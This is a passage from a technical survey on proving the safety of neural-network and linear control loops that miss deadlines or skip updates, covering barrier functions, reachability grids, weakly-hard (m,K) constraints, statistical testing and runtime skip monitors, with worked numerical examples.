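Over the region in question, L is the most that the command can change per unit of distance, λ limits how strongly the input affects h, and B is the highest speed of the state. This form of the inequality is for a barrier condition with a constant α. Solving it for d gives the violation to allow for, d = LλBT/α. With the constants fixed, d is proportional to the gap, so a loop that may skip three steps in a row needs four times the allowance of one that never skips. A designer who can move the official boundary inwards by d gets a strict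 guarantee for the original set.

Bahati and colleagues keep the boundary and change the controller instead. They add a term of strength 1/ε to the command to push h upwards, and prove that the original set is then safe if the hold time is short enough. A stronger push cannot make the allowable gap arbitrarily long, because it also makes the state move faster, so the held command goes out of date sooner. The proof also requires that the input can affect ḣ everywhere on the boundary. The cart with h = 1 − x fails this requirement because its ḣ is minus the speed, which no command can change instantly. It needs a barrier function that accounts for stopping distance.

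In their cruise-control simulations, sampling too slowly broke the safety rule even with the extra term. They also concede that the constants are hard to find in practice, which is one reason they then use the barrier condition as an event trigger.

For a network, L can be large. The theorem also assumes that the controller is safe when it acts continuously, which must be proved separately. The benchmark pendulum from the first section fails when its network acts continuously, so the theorem does not apply to that loop.

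### Proofs that a computer can check line by line

All of these arguments depend on software that computes sets or constants with rounded numbers, and an error in that software could invalidate a proof. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computation with physical motion. An ordinary, fast tool computes a candidate answer, and the prover checks it by formal logic.

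The object they certify is a control envelope, a set of permitted pairs of state and command. It has to satisfy three conditions for some set S of states:

1. After exactly one control period, the state is back in S.
2. During the whole period, the state stays in the safe set.
3. Every permitted command respects the limits of the actuator.

The state may leave S between updates, as long as it remains safe. This gives a larger usable region than methods that require the state to stay in S at all times. The cart fails because a 1.2-second hold from x = 0.9 violates the second condition, wherever the cart is when the hold ends.

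Proving the first two conditions means showing that one set lies inside another. The sets are zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of direction vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A general decision procedure is far too slow for zonotopes with ten or twenty directions, so Hellwig and colleagues use a numerical solver to find a matrix and a vector that express the inner zonotope in terms of the outer one. Their theorem allows a small error, so the prover can confirm the containment even though the solver rounded its numbers.

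They tried the approach on a model of a jet engine and on a cart like the one above, with position, speed and force all limited to 1 and a period of 0.1 seconds. They checked the final containment in both examples by looking at a plot, so neither is yet a complete machine-checked proof, although their theorem supplies the missing step.

An envelope does not depend on how the controller chooses its command, so it covers a neural network as long as something keeps the network's output inside the envelope. It does not cover skipped steps, because the first condition concerns a gap of exactly one period. If gaps may last one, two or three periods, the proof must show that the state is back in S at the end of each possible gap and stays safe throughout the longest gap.

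### How running the network more often can shrink the proved region

With several widely used methods, a verifier proves less about a controller that updates more often, even though such a controller usually performs better because it reacts to newer measurements.

These methods divide the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell, they compute which cells the loop can reach in one control period, then search the resulting graph to find every cell from which the unsafe set might be reachable. If a computed set touches the edge of a cell, they have to count the entire cell as reachable. This rounding happens once per control period, so doubling the update rate doubles the number of roundings in the same amount of time.

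*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studies a network that reads camera images and brakes a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. A second network generates the images from the car's state, so the proof covers the images it can produce, not everything a real camera might see. The paper divides the car's distance and speed into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and the controller runs 20 times a second. When the tool analysed one control period at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, not even for a car almost 60 metres away and nearly at a standstill.

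This happens because the tool counts whole grid cells. In the slowest row of cells, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one period. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the tool adds all 60 centimetres of that cell, and it does the same in the next period. The computed set therefore advances at 12 metres per second, while the real car moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second.

Cai and colleagues reduced the rounding by joining copies of the loop into one large network, so that they could analyse two or three periods at once. With three periods, the tool proved 2,669 cells safe and simulations found 3,463 unsafe, which left 38.7 per cent of the grid undecided. Larger combinations took too long to verify, so the team tried a slower controller instead.

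| Updates per second | Unsafe cells found by simulation | Undecided cells (three periods at once) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% more | 7.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% more | 3.5% |

Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, describe a similar effect without a grid. Their tool can treat each update as a separate event and compute a new enclosure of the reachable set after it, or it can include the updates in one continuous stretch of motion. Each new enclosure adds error, and over many control periods this becomes the main source of imprecision. The second method loses accuracy only when the command jumps as the measured state changes, for example because the actuator accepts only a few fixed values.

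### Verifying a network that never stops updating

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) separates the length of an analysis step from the control period. This makes it possible to analyze a network that acts continuously, which would seem to be the worst case if every update added error.

The test system steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 5 metres per second. Its state is the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from a wing-camera image, and a simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle. The images again come from a generator network. The aim is to show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

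For each of 128 × 128 cells, the method works as follows.

1. Simulate runs from random points in the cell for one analysis step, and draw a region around their start and end points. Enlarge it somewhat in case the simulations missed the extremes.
2. Fit a linear formula to the network's output over that region, and record the largest differences between the two as an uncertainty range.
3. Replace the network by the formula plus the uncertainty. The loop is now an ordinary differential equation, so a standard reachability tool can compute where it goes during the step.
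4. Check that the whole motion, and not just its end, stayed inside the region where the formula applies. If it did not, enlarge the region and repeat.

The reached cells again form a graph, but the tool now rounds once per analysis step, regardless of how often the network updates. The fourth step is to check the states between samples, because a formula that fits at both ends of a step may be wrong in the middle.

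The share of cells for which the tool could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway was:

| Updates per second | Guaranteed cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The figure for continuous updates is not yet fully proved, because it relies on the uncertainty range covering the network's true output, and the range came from samples. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to check the ranges with two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum. The verifiers could not settle about 80 per cent of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours, which leaves a gap in the proof. Where they did finish, they confirmed most ranges and refuted a few that were about 5 per cent too small. With every range widened by 10 per cent, the guaranteed share was 83 per cent, so the result does not depend on small errors of that kind.

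### Physically safer or easier to prove?

The braking study reports how dangerous the car is separately from how much the tool can prove about it, which a single percentage would mix up. When the update rate dropped from 20 a second to 5, the car became slightly more dangerous, since simulations found more starting states that end in a crash. But the undecided share fell by much more, so the tool could prove far more about the car at the lower update rate.

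In the taxiing table, a cell without a guarantee may still be safe, so the table does not show that an aircraft steered once a second keeps to the runway better than one steered ten times a second. The zero at 100 updates a second almost certainly comes from the rounding, not from the aircraft leaving the runway, because a controller that updates that often behaves almost like a continuous one at taxiing speed, and the continuous analysis covers 84 per cent of the cells.

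A loop that sometimes skips the network can therefore be easier to verify than the same loop without skips. A designer may deploy the slower schedule, accepting slightly worse control in return for a guarantee that covers more starting states. That guarantee no longer holds if the loop is later switched to a faster schedule, as the pendulum example shows.

Both studies also compare fixed rates, where every gap between updates has the same length. A loop that skips updates has gaps of different lengths, so the graph of reachable cells would need a separate set of connections for each possible length. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues name varying update rates as the next problem to solve.

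## How can a proof cover every permitted pattern of missed steps?

A safety proof for a loop that misses deadlines usually assumes an (m,K) constraint, which allows at most m misses in any K consecutive control steps. The proof must cover every sequence of runs and misses that satisfies this constraint.

The limit applies to every K consecutive steps of the run, so under a (1,2) constraint two misses are never adjacent. Under (2,3), two misses can be adjacent, but the network must run at the next step. Vreman and colleagues point out that engineers can derive such limits from the tasks on a processor and their worst-case schedule. Some papers count successes instead. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues use m for the number of deadlines met, so their (2,3) means at most one miss in three steps.

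### Three promises for the running example

In the running example, a step at which the network runs takes the state x to 0.5x + w, and a missed step with zero input takes it to 1.2x + w. The disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The worst disturbance always pushes the state outwards. The example assumes that the loop starts with an update, with no earlier misses.

Under (1,2), the worst case is the pattern from the second section, where runs and misses strictly alternate. After the first update, the state never exceeds 0.82, so the loop stays safe indefinitely.

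Under (2,3), the loop can repeat "run, miss, miss". Starting from x = 0, the state at the end of each cycle is 0.36, 0.63, 0.81, 0.95 and then 1.05, so it passes 1 at step 15. Because x = 0 is the safest starting point, no starting state is safe under this promise.

A (2,4) constraint also allows two misses in a row, but at least two runs must separate such a pair from any other miss. From any start up to 0.88, the first pair takes the state to just under 1. Every later pair follows two runs, so it can take the state no higher than about 0.8.

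| Promise | Largest long-run share of misses | Most misses in a row | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1/2 | 1 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| (2,4) | 1/2 | 2 | \|x\| ≤ 0.88 |
| (2,3) | 2/3 | 2 | None |

Neither the share of misses nor the longest burst determines the result. The proof has to use the whole constraint.

### Turning the promise into an automaton

A finite automaton is a diagram of locations joined by arrows. Here, each arrow is labelled "run" or "miss", and every path along the arrows gives a permitted sequence. The automaton for (1,2) has two locations, "just ran" and "just missed". Both kinds of arrow leave "just ran", but only a "run" arrow leaves "just missed". The automaton for (2,3) has three locations, for zero, one or two misses since the last run.

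Most constraints need more memory, because the automaton has to record where the recent misses fell. The smallest automaton for an (m,K) constraint has K!/(m!(K−m)!) locations, which is 10 for (2,5), 4,950 for (2,100) and about 17 trillion for (10,100).

The newest work on this problem, *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification* (2026), replaces the exact automaton with a compressed one. ("Weakly-hard" is the usual name for constraints of this kind.) The compressed automaton accepts every permitted sequence and may accept some forbidden ones, so a safety proof that uses it is still valid. The paper uses it to verify systems for which earlier tools give no answer.

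To combine the automaton with a reachability computation, a tool stores each set of plant states together with a location. It carries out one period of the standard procedure for a "run" arrow and applies the skip input, which does not need the network, for a "miss" arrow.

### The cost of branching

At each step where a miss is possible, the calculation splits into two cases. With no limit on misses, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of runs and misses over 20 steps. A (2,3) constraint reduces this to 223,317, and a (1,2) constraint reduces it to 17,711. Over 100 steps, even the (1,2) constraint permits about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to check one at a time.

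Merging avoids this growth. Two sequences that end in the same location have the same permitted futures, so the tool can enclose their states in one set and continue from there. For (1,2), let R(t) contain the states after a step that ran and M(t) the states after a miss. The calculation needs only

R(t+1) ⊇ run(R(t)) ∪ run(M(t)) and M(t+1) ⊇ miss(R(t)).

This takes at most three one-period calculations per step, or 60 for 20 steps. In the running example, R is [−0.6, 0.6] after the first step. After the second, R is [−0.4, 0.4] and M is [−0.82, 0.82]. Merging loses no precision here, because every interval is centred on zero and the largest one contains the others.

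The tool still has to keep a separate set of states for each location. If it put all states into one set, it would lose the constraint that a run must follow a miss. It would then allow two misses after the first update and compute 1.084, so the proof would fail even though the loop is safe.

With more state variables, merging usually reduces precision, because the enclosing set must have a simple shape, such as a box, and may contain states that no permitted sequence reaches. A neural network makes this worse. Suppose one sequence takes the example's state into [0.3, 0.4] and another takes it into [−0.4, −0.3]. On each interval alone, both ReLU neurons follow a single straight line, so the verifier can calculate the command exactly as −0.7x. The smallest interval that contains both is [−0.4, 0.4], where each ReLU bends. The usual straight-line bounds allow any command between −0.14 and 0.14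 at x = 0, although the network outputs exactly zero there. The verifier can remove this error by splitting the interval again, but that undoes the merge.

Merging can also lose information about how the state depends on the initial state. Two sequences give Taylor models with different polynomials, and the merged model's error interval has to cover the difference between them. The calculation then treats that difference as unrelated to the rest of the state, as in the ẋ = u example.

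### A guarantee with no end date

Merged sets cover only the steps the tool computes. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that proves safety for all time. The tool handles nonlinear plants under an (m,K) constraint, with zero input at missed steps, and works in three stages.

1. Divide the safe set into cells and draw arrows between them, as in the grid methods of the previous section. Compute each cell's arrows twice, once with the controller's command ("run") and once with zero input ("miss"). If a computed set extends beyond the safe set, treat that outcome as unsafe.
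2. Find the cells from which the state stays safe for K steps with at most m misses. The tool works backwards from step K and stores one result for each combination of cell, step and number of misses so far, so it never has to list the sequences.
3. Delete every cell from which K steps can lead to a cell that failed stage 2 or that the tool has already deleted. Repeat until nothing changes.

A state that starts in any remaining cell stays safe for K steps and ends in a remaining cell, so the same argument applies to the next K steps, and so on forever.

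The count of misses restarts at zero with each block of K steps, so the proof also covers some forbidden sequences. Under (2,5), for example, it allows two misses at the end of one block and two more at the start of the next. The proof is still valid, but the tool could reject a safe loop because of these extra sequences. Restarting the count also means the tool needs to track only the number of misses in the current block, not their positions, so even (2,100) is manageable.

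In the running example with (1,2), the restart does not make the method reject any safe starts. Apart from the rounding to cells, the method would accept every start up to |x| = 0.75. It cannot accept more because it allows a miss at the first step, which could take any state beyond 0.75 out of the safe set.

An earlier method, published by Huang, Li and Zhu in 2019, reduced the problem to one dimension, using how fast the state shrinks when the controller runs and how fast it can grow after a miss. This made the calculation quick but very pessimistic, and the method worked well only for a limited range of constraints, such as those that forbid consecutive misses. When Huang and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks from the 2019 paper, it produced no safe starting set for three. For the fourth, it proved a disc of radius 1.947 safe, but the task was to cover a square from −6 to 6 in both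 directions.

SAW proved all four, along with two benchmarks for which the older method's assumptions were unavailable. The slowest had two state variables, a cubic controller and a (2,15) constraint, and took about 12 minutes. A one-variable plant under (2,100) took 81 seconds. Cell size also matters, since the proof for one benchmark succeeded with 100 cells along each axis and failed with 15. All six plants have only one or two state variables, and their controllers are linear or cubic formulas, so these results do not cover neural networks.

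*Safety Verification of Real-Time Control Systems with Flexible Timing* (Gaukler, 2023) also reduces the effect of timing to one dimension, by computing a single number that is guaranteed to bound the state. The thesis allows each sensor and actuator to have its own timing error, which matters for larger machines, where one late signal doesn't necessarily mean the whole control step is lost.

### How far can misses push the loop off course?

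Instead of starting from a safe set, one can ask how far the loop may stray from the run it would have made without misses. Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, define the deviation as

D = max ‖x(t) − x_ideal(t)‖,

where the maximum covers all permitted sequences and all times up to a fixed horizon. If the ideal run always stays further than D from the unsafe set, the loop is safe up to that horizon.

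The plants and controllers are linear, so each arrow of the automaton multiplies the state by a known matrix. Finding D exactly would mean checking every sequence, so Hobbs and colleagues compute upper bounds in three ways. The crudest method puts all the matrices into one interval matrix and ignores the automaton. A more precise method keeps one box of states per location and merges at every step. The most precise method follows every sequence exactly for r steps, merges the results into one box per location, and repeats. It merges less often, but the amount of computation grows like 2^r.

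The methods were tested on an electrical circuit, an electric steering system, an aircraft's pitch control and a small racing car called F1Tenth. Each system used four policies, which combined a choice of command after a miss (hold the last one or apply zero) with a choice about the late computation (abandon it or let it finish). The tests allowed at most three misses in a row over a horizon of 150 steps.

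| Method | Useful bounds, out of 16 cases | Longest completed run |
|---|---|---|
| One interval matrix | 1 | 37 seconds |
| One box per location | 4 | 1.6 seconds |
| Exact for r steps, then merge | 11 | 48 minutes |

The most precise method exceeded the one-hour limit in the other five cases. For the racing car it succeeded only with r = 20, which took 26 minutes. All of these systems have two or three state variables before the analysis adds the stored commands, so merging can be slow even without a network.

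Engineers can also use the bounds to choose a policy. Over 100 starting states, with at most two misses in a row, holding the command and abandoning late computations most often gave the smallest bound for three of the four systems. Zero input did slightly better for the fourth, the steering system. Letting a late computation finish never gave the smallest bound, although it made stability easier to prove for the industrial process that Vreman and colleagues studied. The ranking of the policies depends on the plant and on what the engineer wants to limit.

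A small deviation does not prove safety if the model leaves out disturbances, as this one does. In the running example under (2,3), starting at x = 0.6 without disturbances, the deviation is at most 0.36 and the ideal state never exceeds 0.6, so the state should stay below 0.96. But with disturbances, no starting state is safe under (2,3).

### Including the scheduler in the proof

An (m,K) constraint may permit sequences that the processor can never produce, and a proof that covers them may fail because of one of those sequences. Yeolekar, Metta and colleagues, in *Checking Scheduling-induced Violations of Control Safety Properties*, avoid this by modelling the tasks that compete for the processor. The model includes each task's period, shortest and longest running times, and any delay in its start.

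The tool ConCh encodes the plant, the controller, the tasks and the statement "the loop becomes unsafe" as one logical formula. It passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that finds values that make a formula, which may include arithmetic, true or shows that none exist. If no such values exist, the loop is safe for the chosen number of steps.

The full rules of the scheduler would make the formula too large, so the tool leaves many of them out at first. The solver may then find an impossible violation, in which two tasks use the processor at once or the processor sits idle while a task is waiting. The tool adds a rule that excludes this mistake and tries again until the solver finds a violation that could really happen or no violation remains.

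In one test, the controller of an electric motor shared a processor with four other tasks. In about 90 seconds, after 65 corrections, ConCh found an unsafe run of 50 steps in which the controller missed 17 deadlines. Yeolekar and colleagues also compared ConCh with the deviation tool of Hobbs and colleagues, which used only the fact that at most two misses could occur in a row. The table gives the upper bounds on the motor's speed, in the model's units.

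| Step | No misses | ConCh | Deviation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.61 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.51 |

Modelling the tasks can also reverse the result of a safety check. In the racing car, with zero input at missed steps, the steering state strayed more than the permitted 0.2 from its ideal value when late tasks were allowed to finish. When the processor abandoned late tasks, the tool proved in 53 seconds that the state stayed within the limit.

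These controllers are linear, and the proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. An SMT formula could include a ReLU network, since each neuron follows one of two linear rules, but every neuron would add a choice between two cases at every update. The cruise-control network from the first section has 100 neurons, so five seconds of driving, or 50 updates, would add 5,000 choices to those that the tasks create.

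### Why random testing gives confidence and not proof

Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, replace the search through all sequences with random samples. They draw 50 permitted sequences, take the largest deviation they see, and add a margin of 0.001. They then test this value on many new sequences. If the deviation for any sequence exceeds it, they raise the value to that deviation plus the margin and restart the test. If none does, they accept the value.

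The number of sequences in a test follows from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the unknown probability that a random sequence stays within the proposed bound. Before the test, every value of θ from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. If n sequences all stay within the bound, the probability that θ is still below some level c is

P(θ < c | n successes) = cⁿ⁺¹.

Taking n ≥ ln(1/α) / ln(1/c) is enough to push this below a small number α. The paper uses c = 0.99 and α = 2.39 × 10⁻⁶, which gives an n of about 1,288. This number does not depend on the length of the run or on how many sequences the constraint permits.

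Ghosh and colleagues obtained results in about three seconds or less, including for systems on which a reachability method had run for over an hour without finishing. But an accepted value means only that, very probably, at least 99 per cent of sequences stay within it, and the rest may include a dangerous one.

In the running example, (2,3) permits 5,768 sequences of 15 steps that begin with a run. From x = 0, with the worst disturbance, exactly four of them take the state past 1. A test with 1,288 random sequences has a 41 per cent chance of drawing none of the four. The result would then be that at least 99 per cent of sequences are safe, which is true, but the loop is still unsafe.

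The published results show the same weakness. For an unstable plant with zero input at missed steps, 50 repetitions of the procedure gave an average bound of 14.97 with a standard deviation of 1.17. Each bound is 0.001 more than a deviation that actually occurred, so if two bounds differ by more than 0.001, the lower one must be below the true maximum. Given the spread, many of the bounds were too small.

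Ghosh and colleagues also draw every permitted sequence with equal probability. A real processor may miss deadlines in bursts when it is overloaded, which would make some dangerous sequences more common than they are in the test. The method can use a different distribution if someone knows what it is.

All the tested systems are linear, but the sample-size formula would work equally well for a neural network because the test only requires simulating the loop. Xu and colleagues sensibly use these random-sample tests to search for a promising schedule, then check the chosen schedule with a method that covers every case.

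### Testing stability with the joint spectral radius

For linear loops, the standard way to prove stability is to show that the joint spectral radius is below 1. For a set of mode matrices A₁, …, Aₙ, this growth rate is

ρ = lim (k → ∞) max ‖Aᵢₖ ⋯ Aᵢ₂Aᵢ₁‖^(1/k),

where the maximum covers all sequences of k modes.

This definition allows the modes to occur in any order, whereas an (m,K) constraint forbids some orders. Vreman and colleagues build the constraint into the matrices. They give the state one slot for each location of the automaton and leave every slot empty except the current one. Each "run" or "miss" matrix updates the state and moves it to the next location's slot. If the constraint forbids the step, the matrix sets everything to zero, so forbidden sequences cannot produce growth.

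For the running example under (1,2), with slots for "just ran" and "just missed", the "run" matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the "miss" matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1.2, 0). Multiplying the "miss" matrix by itself gives zero because two misses in a row are impossible. The state shrinks most slowly when runs and misses alternate, which multiplies it by 0.6 every two steps, so ρ = √0.6 ≈ 0.77. Under (2,3), ρ is the cube root of 0.72, about 0.90. The example is therefore stable under both constraints, but it is safe only under (1,2).

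Vreman and colleagues also prove that a stricter constraint never has a larger joint spectral radius. A stability proof for (1,3) therefore covers (1,4), (1,5) and so on without further computation. Their industrial process is stable under all four policies for one miss in three or more steps. For two misses in six steps, they prove stability under every policy except the one that abandons late computations and applies zero.

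For the racing car, stability was proved for more consecutive misses than safety was. Xu and colleagues applied zero input at missed steps and allowed a deviation of at most 0.01. With one miss at a time, the bound on the joint spectral radius was 0.944 and the deviation was at most 0.0070, so the car met the limit. With two misses in a row, the bound on the joint spectral radius rose only to 0.959, which still guarantees stability, but the deviation bound rose to 0.0169. That bound is pessimistic, so the car may still be within the limit, but nobody has proved that it is.

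The test needs a finite list of matrices, so it suits linear controllers. It can also be used for a ReLU network in a region where the network follows a single linear rule, such as a small area around the target. A separate proof must then show that the state stays in that region, even when steps are missed.

### Can any of this handle a neural network today?

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to verify a neural network controller under an (m,K) constraint. Recent research has concentrated on the constraints and on how to schedule several controllers together. In *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis in Weakly Hard Control Systems*, Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues (2025) treat stability, safety and scheduling as one problem and test their method on standard automotive benchmarks. Xu and colleagues use neural networks to estimate the plant's state, but the controller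 that may miss its deadline is a linear formula.

The existing methods could be combined to fill the gap. The second and third stages of SAW use only the arrows between cells, so the type of controller that produced the arrows doesn't matter. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues already compute such arrows for a neural network that runs at a fixed rate. Adding "miss" arrows with zero input would be easy because they need no network analysis.

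The difficulty is the number of cells. With 50 cells along each axis, a plant with two state variables has 2,500 cells, and the six-variable cruise control would have more than 15 billion. Keeping one reachable set for each location of the automaton avoids the grid. For the cruise control under (1,2), this would take about three times as many one-period calculations as a loop that never misses a step, and current tools could manage that many. It is an open question whether the merged sets would stay small enough to prove anything over 50 steps.

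## When may a running system choose to skip the network?

A control loop that decides when to skip can check the state before each skip. It then needs no (m,K) guarantee, because the current state determines whether the controller has to run.

Huang and colleagues worked out such a check for linear plants that receive zero input at skipped steps. The plant follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where the disturbance w always lies in a known set W. The designer prepares the check before the loop starts:

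1. Compute an invariant set S inside the safe set.
2. Compute B(S), the set of all states from which one step with zero input ends inside S, whatever the disturbance.
3. Intersect the two sets. The result is the strengthened safe set, S′ = B(S) ∩ S.

If the matrix A is invertible, the second step has the formula B(S) = A⁻¹(S ⊖ W), where S ⊖ W is the set of points that stay in S no matter which disturbance from W is added to them.

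At every step of the loop, a monitor checks whether the measured state is in S′. If it is, a skipping rule may run the controller or skip it; otherwise, the controller has to run.

In the running example, S is the interval [−1, 1]. Shrinking it by 0.1 at each end to allow for the disturbance leaves [−0.9, 0.9], and dividing by the growth factor of 1.2 gives [−0.75, 0.75]. The loop may therefore skip the network whenever |x| is at most 0.75. At x = 0.76, a single skip could take the state to 1.012, which is outside S.

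Suppose the loop starts at x = 0, skips whenever the monitor permits it and meets the worst disturbance at every step. Over six skips in a row, the state climbs to 0.1, 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.99. The monitor then forces a run, and the state falls back to 0.60. Under a (2,3) constraint, which never allows more than two misses in a row, no starting state was safe. The monitor can safely allow longer gaps because it always runs the network at the states where a skip would be dangerous.

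### Why the skipping rule needs no proof

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the state at time t is in S.

- If the controller runs, the next state is in S because S is invariant.
- If the rule skips the controller, the state must be in S′, since the monitor permits skips nowhere else. The next state is then in S by the definition of B(S).

Either way, the state at time t+1 is in S, and the same argument applies to the next step, so the state stays in S as long as it starts there.

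This argument holds no matter how the rule chooses. The rule can be an unverified neural network or even a coin toss. A bad rule may waste fuel or computing time, but it cannot make the loop unsafe.

The guarantee depends on the plant model, the range of disturbances and the measured state, and the threshold must be lowered by the possible measurement error. The controller must also finish in time whenever the monitor triggers a run. If an overloaded processor misses the deadline at x = 0.9, the state can reach 1.18. For a physical plant, the guarantee also needs a set that contains every state the plant can reach between control steps.

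A strengthened safe set is valid only for the skip input it was computed for. If the actuator holds the last command v instead of applying zero, the condition in the running example becomes |1.2x + v| ≤ 0.9. With the held command of −0.7 from the earlier calculation, the monitor would permit the first skip. It would permit the second only if x is at least −0.17, which rules out the skip that took the state to −1.184.

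### How much a car saved by skipping its controller

Huang and colleagues tested the method on an adaptive cruise control that has to stay 120 to 180 units of distance behind another car. The controller being skipped was a robust model predictive controller, not a neural network. At every step, it solves an optimisation problem to plan the next ten inputs, with a margin for disturbances, and applies only the first. A neural network decided when to skip it.

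A predictive controller makes the invariant set relatively easy to find. Huang and colleagues prove that the states for which the optimisation problem has a solution form an invariant set, as long as every plan ends in a region that a simple local controller can keep the state inside.

The skipping rule was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards and penalties. Its inputs were the current state and the latest disturbance, and it received separate penalties for using energy and for letting the state leave S′. For comparison, a simple rule skipped the controller whenever the monitor permitted it. In the main test, the speed of the car ahead rose and fell in a regular wave with a little random variation.

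Over 500 cases of 100 steps each, the simple rule cut fuel use by an average of 16.28 per cent and the learned rule by 23.83 per cent, compared with running the controller at every step. The simple rule probably saves less because skipping at every opportunity lets the state drift out of S′, and the controller then has to use fuel to bring it back.

With the learned rule, the loop skipped an average of 79.4 steps out of 100. A run of the predictive controller took 0.12 seconds on average, and the monitor and rule together took 0.02 seconds at every step. Skipping cut the total computation time for 100 steps from 12 seconds to about 4.5, almost half of which was spent on the monitor and rule. The average controller run on this computer was also longer than the control period of 0.1 seconds, so a real car would have missed the deadline, although a simulation can wait for the result.

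Fuel savings were larger when the car ahead varied its speed less, which Huang and colleagues attribute to easier learning. A narrower range of speeds would also keep the state inside S′ for longer, whatever the rule had learned. Savings were also generally larger when the speed changes were more regular, but they were still large when the car ahead changed speed completely at random. Huang and colleagues suspect that the predictive controller performed badly in that case, which would make it easier to beat.

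### What changes when the skipped controller is a network?

The induction in the proof works for any controller with a known invariant set, including a neural network. The running example has a ReLU network as its controller, and its threshold of 0.75 is valid. In their work on switching between controllers, Wang and colleagues write that this skipping method cannot be applied to neural network controllers, which is too strong as a statement about the proof. The difficulty is finding S, since the formulas for linear and predictive controllers do not apply to an ordinary network.

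Wang and colleagues solve this by replacing the network with polynomials, for which invariant sets are easier to compute. They use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the network's outputs on a regular grid. For one input s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree d for a function κ is

B(s) = Σ κ(a/d) · C(d, a) · sᵃ(1 − s)^(d−a), summed over a = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, a) is the number of ways to choose a items out of d. The formula is a weighted average of d + 1 samples of the function, and samples near s get the most weight.

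The polynomial approximation is weak where a ReLU bends. A single ReLU, max(0, x), bends at zero, and a polynomial cannot match the bend exactly because it is smooth. On the interval from −1 to 1, the approximation's largest error is 0.25 for degree 3, 0.19 for degree 5 and 0.16 for degree 7. Splitting the interval at zero removes the error, because the function is a straight line on each half and a polynomial of degree 1 fits it exactly.

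Wang and colleagues found much the same with a trained network that controls a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables. They scaled the network's commands to lie between −1 and 1.

| Approximation | Error bound |
|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 | 0.27 |
| One polynomial, degree 5 | 0.169 |
| One polynomial, degree 7 | 0.163 |
| Three polynomials on separate regions, degree 3 | 0.102 |

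The method then treats the approximation error as an extra disturbance and searches for a polynomial v(x) whose value never increases from one step to the next, whatever the disturbance, and is positive everywhere outside the safe set. All states with v(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant set inside the safe set. A solver for semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices, looks for a v that makes this set as large as possible.

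With one polynomial of degree 3, the error bound was so large that the solver returned an empty set. A polynomial of degree 7 gave a usable set after 41 hours. The three-region version gave a larger set in about two hours.

### Switching to another controller instead of applying zero

Wang and colleagues permit a controller only when the current state is in that controller's invariant set. A learned rule chooses the controller, and if its choice is not permitted, a guard replaces it with a permitted controller selected at random.

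This is safe because after a permitted controller runs, the state is in that controller's invariant set, and at least that controller is still permitted at the next step. The state therefore never leaves the union of the invariant sets, which rules out the unlimited growth that switching caused in the A–B example.

For the oscillator, both controllers were networks. For a cruise control, the system chose between a network and a linear formula, so selecting the formula amounted to skipping the network and using a fallback. Each test used 500 random starting states.

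| | Learned switching with guard | Controller 1 only | Controller 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator: safe runs | 100% | 86.4% | 95.6% |
| Oscillator: energy | 127.8 | 130.1 | 164.1 |
| Cruise control: safe runs | 100% | 97.4% (formula) | 99% (network) |
| Cruise control: energy | 835.7 | 854.8 (formula) | 997.5 (network) |

Switching used only about 2 per cent less energy than the more efficient single controller, so its main benefit was safety. The test also put the single controllers at a disadvantage, because it drew starting states from the union of the two sets, and some of those states lay outside the set where a given controller has a guarantee.

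Wang and colleagues' rule could not select zero input for the running example, because the plant is unstable and a controller that always applies zero therefore has no invariant set. Huang and colleagues' monitor only requires zero input to be safe for one step, after which another controller can take over. A designer could combine the two methods by computing all states from which one zero-input step ends in the union of the invariant sets. The loop could then skip every controller, including any networks, at those states.

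### Leaving the network unproven

A Simplex architecture pairs an unproven controller, here a neural network, with a simpler baseline controller that has a safety proof. A decision module lets the network act until its next command might put the system in a state from which the baseline can't recover. Designers therefore don't need to search for the network's invariant set.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching condition from a barrier function h for the baseline. The method, which they call Bb-Simplex, predicts the value of h one control period η ahead with a Taylor polynomial:

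ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + ηḣ + ½η²ḧ + …

All the derivatives are for the network's proposed command u. Let λ(u) be the largest error that the missing terms could cause, over a box of states that the designer specifies. The baseline takes over if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0,

or if the state is close enough to the edge of the box to leave it within one period. The second test is necessary because λ(u) is only valid inside the box.

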